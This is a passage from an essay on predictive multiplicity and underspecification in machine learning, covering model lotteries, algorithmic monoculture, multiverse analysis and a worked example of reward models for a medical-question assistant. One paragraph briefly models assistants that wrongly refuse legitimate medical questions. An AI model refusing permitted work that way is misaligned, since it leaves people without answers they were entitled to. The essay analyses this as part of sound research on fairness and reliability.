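| Choice that settles whose interests count | Replacing split votes with the majority's answer before training | Using it only where raters are unanimous, because the labels are then the same either way |

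More evidence can also turn a value judgement into an empirical question. If the engineer asks people to rate the action that hurts the bystander and they all reject it, the engineer can estimate the bystander's weight from the ratings. If half approve and half reject it, the ratings show the disagreement but don't determine how to resolve it. Even unanimous ratings show only what the raters think, and the raters may not include any bystanders.

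Some choices are hard to classify as value judgements or not. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, such as the assumption that Maria plays chess to win, are about what a person wants, but that person's behaviour alone can't confirm them.

### Is it wrong to pick a model at random?

Sometimes there is no reason to prefer either of two models. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that if fitting one was justified, fitting the other was equally justified. Someone rejected by the chosen model but not by the other may still feel wronged. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) raises this worry for medicine, arguing that patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. That seems a good reason to tell patients when such models disagree about them. It's a weaker reason against choosing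 a model at random, since always using the same one out of habit would leave patients no better informed.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's aims. A lender that uses a poor model may lose money, but it doesn't owe applicants a duty to make money efficiently. The exceptions are decisions that violate some other right, such as a right to be judged by the criteria the decision-maker promised to use or a right not to face racial discrimination. In *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), Jain, Wang and colleagues note that on this definition a model from the Rashomon set can't be arbitrary, because it serves the decision-maker as well as any other.

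Creel and Hellman think the problem arises when many lenders or employers use the same model. Someone the model misjudges then loses a whole range of opportunities, and the model's usefulness to each company may not justify so much harm. They recommend keeping a set of about equally good models and drawing one at random for each decision.

### One model used everywhere

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared model doesn't leave more people without jobs if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms each hire a different candidate from a pool of three. A given candidate gets no job in 2 of 6 cases, or a third, if both firms use the same random ranking, and in 12 of 36 cases, also a third, if they use separate random rankings.

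This reply depends on scarcity, which limits how far it applies to language models, because an assistant can answer one person's question without refusing another's. Suppose five assistants each wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate medical questions. If they share a model, 10% of those questions get no answer from any of them. If their errors are independent, only 0.001% do. But separate models also give people who make dangerous requests more chances to get an answer. If each assistant wrongly answers 10% of those requests, someone who tries all five gets an answer 10% of the time with a shared model and 41% of the time with independent ones. Real models would fall in between, since similar training data make their errors overlap.

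A shared model can also waste information, because independent models collectively contain more of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when several decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if that algorithm is more accurate than the one each used before. Hedden and Raghavan show that pooling independent estimates can recover the lost information. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent estimates chose the best workers. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms sharing a single estimate did worst.

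Hedden and Raghavan consider lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared model. If a good option happens to do badly in its first few trials, users who share all their information may never try it again, while separate groups each have a chance to discover it. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better of two options more often. But large platforms already experiment deliberately, and even a little variety in what users want can produce enough exploration.

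### Claims and lotteries

Another objection to always using one model is that it can override people's claims to the resource being allocated. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery overrides the other's claim. Broome extends this to unequal claims, with the lottery giving better odds to stronger ones. A patient with a 49% chance of survival should therefore still have some chance of getting the kidney when competing with a patient whose chance of survival is 51%.

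Brad Hooker objected that a lottery is very unfair when claims differ greatly, as when one patient would die without a medicine and another would lose only a finger. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving the strongest claimants what they need and holding a lottery among those near the cutoff.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery, and say Broome gives no argument that they do. They add that even if Broome is right, a lottery can be less fair than no lottery. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, choosing the stronger claimant comes closer to them than tossing a coin. This objection is good against equal odds but weaker against a lottery whose odds follow the evidence.

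Lotteries are also wrong for some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts, not by comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning seems to apply to an assistant deciding whether a request is dangerous, since no one is owed a chance of an answer to a dangerous request.

### What it costs to keep several models

The loss in accuracy from using a lottery can be small. Using Swiss records, Jain and colleagues simulated giving job-search help to the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People selected by every model got a place, and people selected by only some entered a lottery, with odds that depended on how many models selected them. With one type of model, the lottery assigned about a third of the places, but the share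 of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. In a separate simulation, a lottery near the cutoff reduced expected benefit by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, it also reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%.

However, equally accurate models may all overlook the same people. *Allocation Multiplicity* tested this with realistic patient records and a health programme that had too few places. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model, depending on how the researchers generated the models. Two of the models' selections agreed on a given patient about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn from all the equally successful ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because finding many of those other selections would require knowing in advance who was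 qualified. Still, a lottery among models can't help someone whom they all reject, just as an ensemble of reward models can't remove an error that its members share. A lottery also makes little difference when the models mostly agree, which *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* finds can be true even of a large set.

Ganesh and colleagues also point out that someone who follows advice based on one model to get a better decision may have wasted their effort if another model replaces it. Averaging the models avoids this as long as the set of models stays the same. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), much of the research on conflicting predictions favours such ensembles. But averaging again gives each person a fixed answer, so if every institution uses the same average, the people it misjudges can't get a different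 decision elsewhere.

Averaging the models and drawing one at random both involve deciding how much the bystander counts. Averaging the weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) gives (0.9, 0.2), which always approves the harmful action, with an output of 0.3. Drawing one of the two at random approves it half the time. If an engineer includes two more models that ignore the bystander, that rises to three quarters, so choosing which models to draw from is also a choice about whose interests count.

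## How can the choice be made visible and justified?

Averaging several models, drawing one at random and keeping the first one trained all involve choices that the data don't settle. A developer can still find out how much depends on these choices and explain them. One way to do so has five steps:

1. State what the data could not distinguish, even if there were unlimited data of the same kind.
2. Check whether the intended use depends on it.
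3. Retrain with other seeds, penalties and normalizations, and report how much the results that matter vary.
4. Collect data that would separate the remaining candidates.
5. If a tie remains, record the rule that broke it, who chose the rule and why.

In this hypothetical example, a company is building an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. It trains ten reward models on the same 50,000 comparisons, changing only the random seed, and each predicts about 72% of held-out comparisons correctly. The company's language model then writes several responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. All ten reward models rank the two leading responses in the same order for 700 prompts. For the other 300, at least one model ranks them differently.

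### Steps 1 and 2: what is open, and whether it matters

Step 1 takes an engineer a day or two and needs no computing. The company finds three things that more data of the same kind would never settle. First, each prompt's scores have a free constant. Second, the comparisons are anonymous, so they don't show how much an answer matters to each patient. Third, none of the prompts was about taking two medicines together, so the data don't fix the scores for such questions. Enough comparisons would settle the order of two responses to an ordinary prompt, so that order is not on the list. Most of the 300 disagreements are therefore near ties.

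The list is harder to write when no theorem covers the method. An engineer can look for two solutions that fit equally well but differ somewhere, as R1 and R2 did in the two-button world. Finding such a pair proves that there is a tie, but a failed search is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

In step 2, the company compares the list with its plans. It will use the scores to choose between responses to the same prompt, where the ambiguity in the constants is harmless. It had also planned to pass a question to a pharmacist whenever the best score fell below zero, but it drops that plan because whether a score falls below zero depends on the constants.

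Two pharmacists then read the 300 disputed pairs. In 180 of them the responses differ only in wording, so either would do. In the other 120, one response states a dose and the other tells the patient to ask a pharmacist first. At five minutes a pair, the reading takes each pharmacist 25 hours, and it narrows the prompts where the choice matters from 30% to 12%.

The answer to step 2 holds only for the conditions someone checked. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained small networks with different seeds to imitate the same expert. They used a program to find every state each policy could reach, and confirmed that some networks behaved identically although they relied on different inputs. When the environment changed, combining these networks could work better than using one of them, because the hidden differences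 now affected their behavior. Nobody can check open-ended conversations this exhaustively.

### Step 3: retrain and report the spread

Scientists in other fields use multiverse analysis for this step. They list the defensible options for each decision in a study, run every combination and look at the range of results. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, did this for a published study of how automatic testing affects programmers' reviews of each other's code. Nine decisions with at least two options each gave 3,072 versions of the analysis. Only six reproduced the published result, and each of the nine decisions could reverse the finding.

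That is one study, which Cassee and Feldt chose because its statistical method leaves researchers a lot of freedom. The share of versions that agree also depends on which options someone lists, so it is not the probability that a finding is true. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a similar exercise on a study that used machine learning to classify text, and the results mostly confirmed the direction of the original effects. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test in which independent analysts rechecked 100 findings from the social sciences. About 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite one.

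The invented company can vary three decisions. It can use a weak or a strong penalty on large weights in the reward models. It can combine the ten scores by taking their mean or by taking the lowest. It can set the zero point by making each prompt's scores sum to zero or by giving a standard reply a score of zero. The result that matters is how often the combined score favours the cautious response on the 120 important prompts.

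| Penalty | Combined score | Cautious response wins, if scores sum to zero | Cautious response wins, if the standard reply scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Mean | 55% | 55% |
| Weak | Lowest | 60% | 80% |
| Strong | Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Strong | Lowest | 55% | 75% |

The company should report the range, 50% to 80%, and which decision causes it. To find this out, Rewolinski and colleagues propose comparing versions that differ in only one decision, measuring the spread within each such group, and averaging over the groups. Changing the penalty always moves the result by 5 points. Changing the way of combining scores moves it by 5 or 25 points, or 15 on average. Changing the zero point has no effect when scores are combined by taking the mean, but moves the result by 20 points when the lowest score is used. For a decision that matters only in some versions, Rewolinski and colleagues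 recommend averaging over those versions alone and stating what share of the total they make up, so the company would report that the zero point moves the result by 20 points in half the versions.

A common alternative is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the decisions, but this can miss decisions whose effects depend on each other. Rewolinski and colleagues give an example with three decisions. Changing either of the first two always shifts accuracy by 5 points, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the other, so the regression gives both an importance of zero. It ranks the third decision highest, although changing it shifts accuracy by only 4 points.

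Seeds need the same treatment as deliberate choices. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three training runs for each. It measures how far a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning.

| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

Someone who ran only the second seed would conclude that the faithfulness objective is far better, but with only the third they would conclude that it is worse. Every run's result was statistically significant, but this does not rule out such an error because the test accounts for random variation in evaluating one trained model, not in training it.

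Other results hold when the seed changes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports on models trained on politically unbalanced text, using three base models, five training paths and three seeds. The main pattern was that training amplified the imbalance, and it appeared with every seed. Paths that used DPO generally varied less between seeds than the others, possibly because the reinforcement learning method in the comparison trains on responses the model samples during training, which adds another source of randomness.

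In the invented case, individual reward models with the weak penalty favour the cautious response on 43% to 68% of the 120 prompts. With that much variation, the penalty's 5-point effect could be luck, because it was measured by comparing two batches of ten models. The 20-point effect of the zero point can't come from retraining, because the company applied both conventions to the same saved scores.

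This also means only the penalty requires new training. At $500 a run, ten more reward models cost $5,000. Retraining a large language model costs far more, so developers often skip this step. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies on a single trained model for most of its results, because testing one model many times costs much less than training another. To keep costs down, Banerjee and colleagues trained only the final layers of their ten reward models separately.

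### Measuring how much the models disagree

Researchers have several measures of predictive multiplicity, the extent to which equally accurate models give different answers. One of them, self-consistency, is the chance that two models drawn at random from the set agree on a case. For K models, it is the number of agreeing pairs divided by K(K − 1)/2. If ten models split 7 to 3 on a prompt, 21 + 3 = 24 of the 45 pairs agree, so self-consistency is 53%. Suppose the models split 9 to 1 on 100 of the company's 300 disputed prompts, 7 to 3 on another 100, and evenly on the rest. Average self-consistency over all 1,000 prompts is then 88%.

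Ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least one model disagrees with the one in use, is 30% here. Both figures describe the same ten models, and a company that wants to look good would quote self-consistency. Ganesh and colleagues note in their table of such measures that adding a model can't lower ambiguity but can move self-consistency either way. Comparing the ambiguity of ten models with that of a hundred is therefore misleading.

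*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that someone will return to prison after release. The researchers built new scoring models from records of about 17,500 releases. Retraining alone might have found few good alternatives, so they searched the Rashomon set directly. They used an optimization program to find models that stayed within one percentage point of the starting model's training error while making error rates as equal as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 models from ten starting points.

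On 1,881 people released in 2019, two of these models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. By the study's formula, average agreement between 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time could be as low as 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. They weren't near-copies, since their weights on each fact about a person varied a lot.

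The models may agree partly because of what the researchers required of them. Every model had to lower a person's score when that person made progress in rehabilitation, and had to treat groups about equally. The researchers suggest that these requirements left fewer models that could disagree, whereas earlier studies that required only accuracy often found more disagreement. These requirements are also regularizers, but a prison service can explain them to a prisoner.

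The search was feasible because the models are simple sums of whole-number points. Even so, the program had up to four hours per starting point to find the first model and up to two more for each search, and it ran out of time before proving that any solution was the best.

### What a reported spread can miss

A set of retrained models covers only the training procedures someone tried. The company's ten reward models share a base model, so they can't show how reward models built on a different one would rank responses. Listing the whole Rashomon set would solve this, but according to Jain and colleagues that is feasible only for some simple models, such as small decision trees, and not for neural networks. Ganesh and colleagues describe methods that save computation by avoiding retraining, for example by examining how sharply the error rises around one trained model, or by randomly switching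 off parts of it. These methods search near one solution and could miss a very different one.

The recidivism study has the same limit. Its 91% figure covers only the models that the search returned, and the researchers leave open whether some other model in the set would give a particular person a different result.

Because all ten models can make the same error, the company's pharmacists also read 100 of the 700 unanimous prompts. They find three on which every model prefers an answer with an outdated dose. If the rest are similar, the models make this error on about 20 of the 700.

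A developer can also choose the spread it reports. If the company published only the versions that use the mean, its range would shrink from 50–80% to 50–55%. Adding many nearly identical versions could have a similar effect by making the unusual ones harder to notice. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects, and that there is no "correct" multiverse. Ganesh and colleagues describe a related trick, where a developer searches many equally accurate models for one that happens to pass a fairness test.

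Preregistration makes this kind of selection harder. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, used it in interpretability research on small networks that solve equations from physics. They developed their analysis on some equations, then wrote five predictions, with thresholds and scoring rules, into their code. Before training networks on three new equations, they stored a dated fingerprint of the code, which would reveal any later edit. To pass a test, a result had to exceed those of 95% of comparison networks, which were untrained or had learned other equations. Most tests also required the result to exceed that level by a fixed margin. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual tests passed.

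This is good evidence that the networks represent parts of their own equations. It is weaker evidence about sparse dictionaries, since only six of the 24 tests concerned dictionary features. The approach also needed little compute in this case, as all the experiments took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. Preregistration stops researchers from moving a threshold after seeing the results, but they can still set an easy one beforehand. Patil and colleagues counted a prediction as confirmed if two thirds of its tests passed.

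### Step 4: collect the data that would decide

The company now knows where its candidates disagree in ways that matter, so it can collect data there instead of buying more of the usual comparisons. It asks 20 people, half of them patients and half pharmacists, to compare the two responses on each of the 120 prompts. At $3 each, these 2,400 comparisons cost $7,200. Another 1,000 comparisons, on questions about taking two medicines together, cost $3,000 and fill the gap from step 1.

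Before seeing any answers, the company decides to treat a prompt as settled if at least 16 of the 20 people agree. If opinion were evenly split, a prompt would pass by chance about 1.2% of the time, so one or two of the 120 prompts might look settled when they aren't. Eighty of the prompts pass. The company adds the new comparisons to its data and retrains the ten reward models for another $5,000.

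Collecting data where models disagree doesn't always help, as Gleave and Irving found when their reward models were very similar. Sometimes a new kind of data is also needed, such as several answers from the same person.

### Step 5: name the rule that broke the tie

On the last 40 prompts, most patients want the dose and most pharmacists want the patient to ask first. More votes wouldn't resolve this, so someone has to decide. The company's record might read as follows:

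- **Rule:** where patients and pharmacists disagree about stating a dose, prefer the response that tells the patient to ask first.
- **Chosen by:** the head of medical safety, after a meeting with two patient representatives.
- **Reason:** an unnecessary call to a pharmacist wastes a few minutes, while a wrong dose can do lasting harm.
- **Rejected alternative:** counting all votes equally, which would have favoured stating the dose on 26 of the 40 prompts.
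- **Who loses:** patients who can't easily reach a pharmacist.

Writing this justification takes an afternoon. The greater burden is that a named person has to defend the decision, and a patient left worse off by it can now object. "Earlier teams did it this way" would not be a good enough reason. Cassee and Feldt found that many of 14 software studies using the same statistical method gave no reason for their main settings, or only cited previous studies that had used them.

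One example of a named rule is the recidivism researchers' proposal to give each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. They justify it by the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. They add that the person being scored is the one harmed by a score that is too high, and usually can't see the scoring rule or challenge it.

The rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43.0% for an ordinary scoring model of the same type, but it missed 31.1% of those who returned, compared with 17.0%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, that is about 200 fewer false alarms and about 75 more misses. Part of the difference may come from the search for equal error rates rather than from the rule. Accuracy averaged over the two groups was almost the same, at about 70%, so it gives little reason to prefer either one. The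 choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which the researchers discuss openly.

Under this rule, adding a model to the set can lower a person's score but never raise it, so the result still depends on how long someone searches for models and how much error they allow. A prison service that adopted the rule would have to fix both limits in advance and justify them too.

### What developers disclose now

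Outsiders can check few of these steps for the leading language models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the two models' training data and methods as undisclosed. The system card for Claude Opus 5 has one section on training data and process and another on crowd workers, which together take up less than a page. That leaves little room there to explain how Anthropic combines the votes of raters who disagree, or which penalties it uses and why.

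*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. Its announcement, "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Public values of this kind help with step 5 because outsiders can check decisions against them. But the values can conflict. On the 40 disputed prompts, harm minimization favours telling the patient to ask first, while human agency favours stating the dose. Readers also can't infer from a description of intended behaviour which loss, penalty or pool of raters the developer used, since many training procedures could aim at the same behaviour. If an assistant refuses to state a dose, a patient can't tell whether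 the refusal results from a stated value, the raters' votes or a random seed.

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, but much of what the five steps produce doesn't reveal those methods. The hypothetical company could publish the 120 prompts, the range from 50% to 80%, the 40 prompts on which people remained split and the rule it adopted for them. A patient group could then dispute the rule, and competitors wouldn't have enough information to rebuild the reward models.
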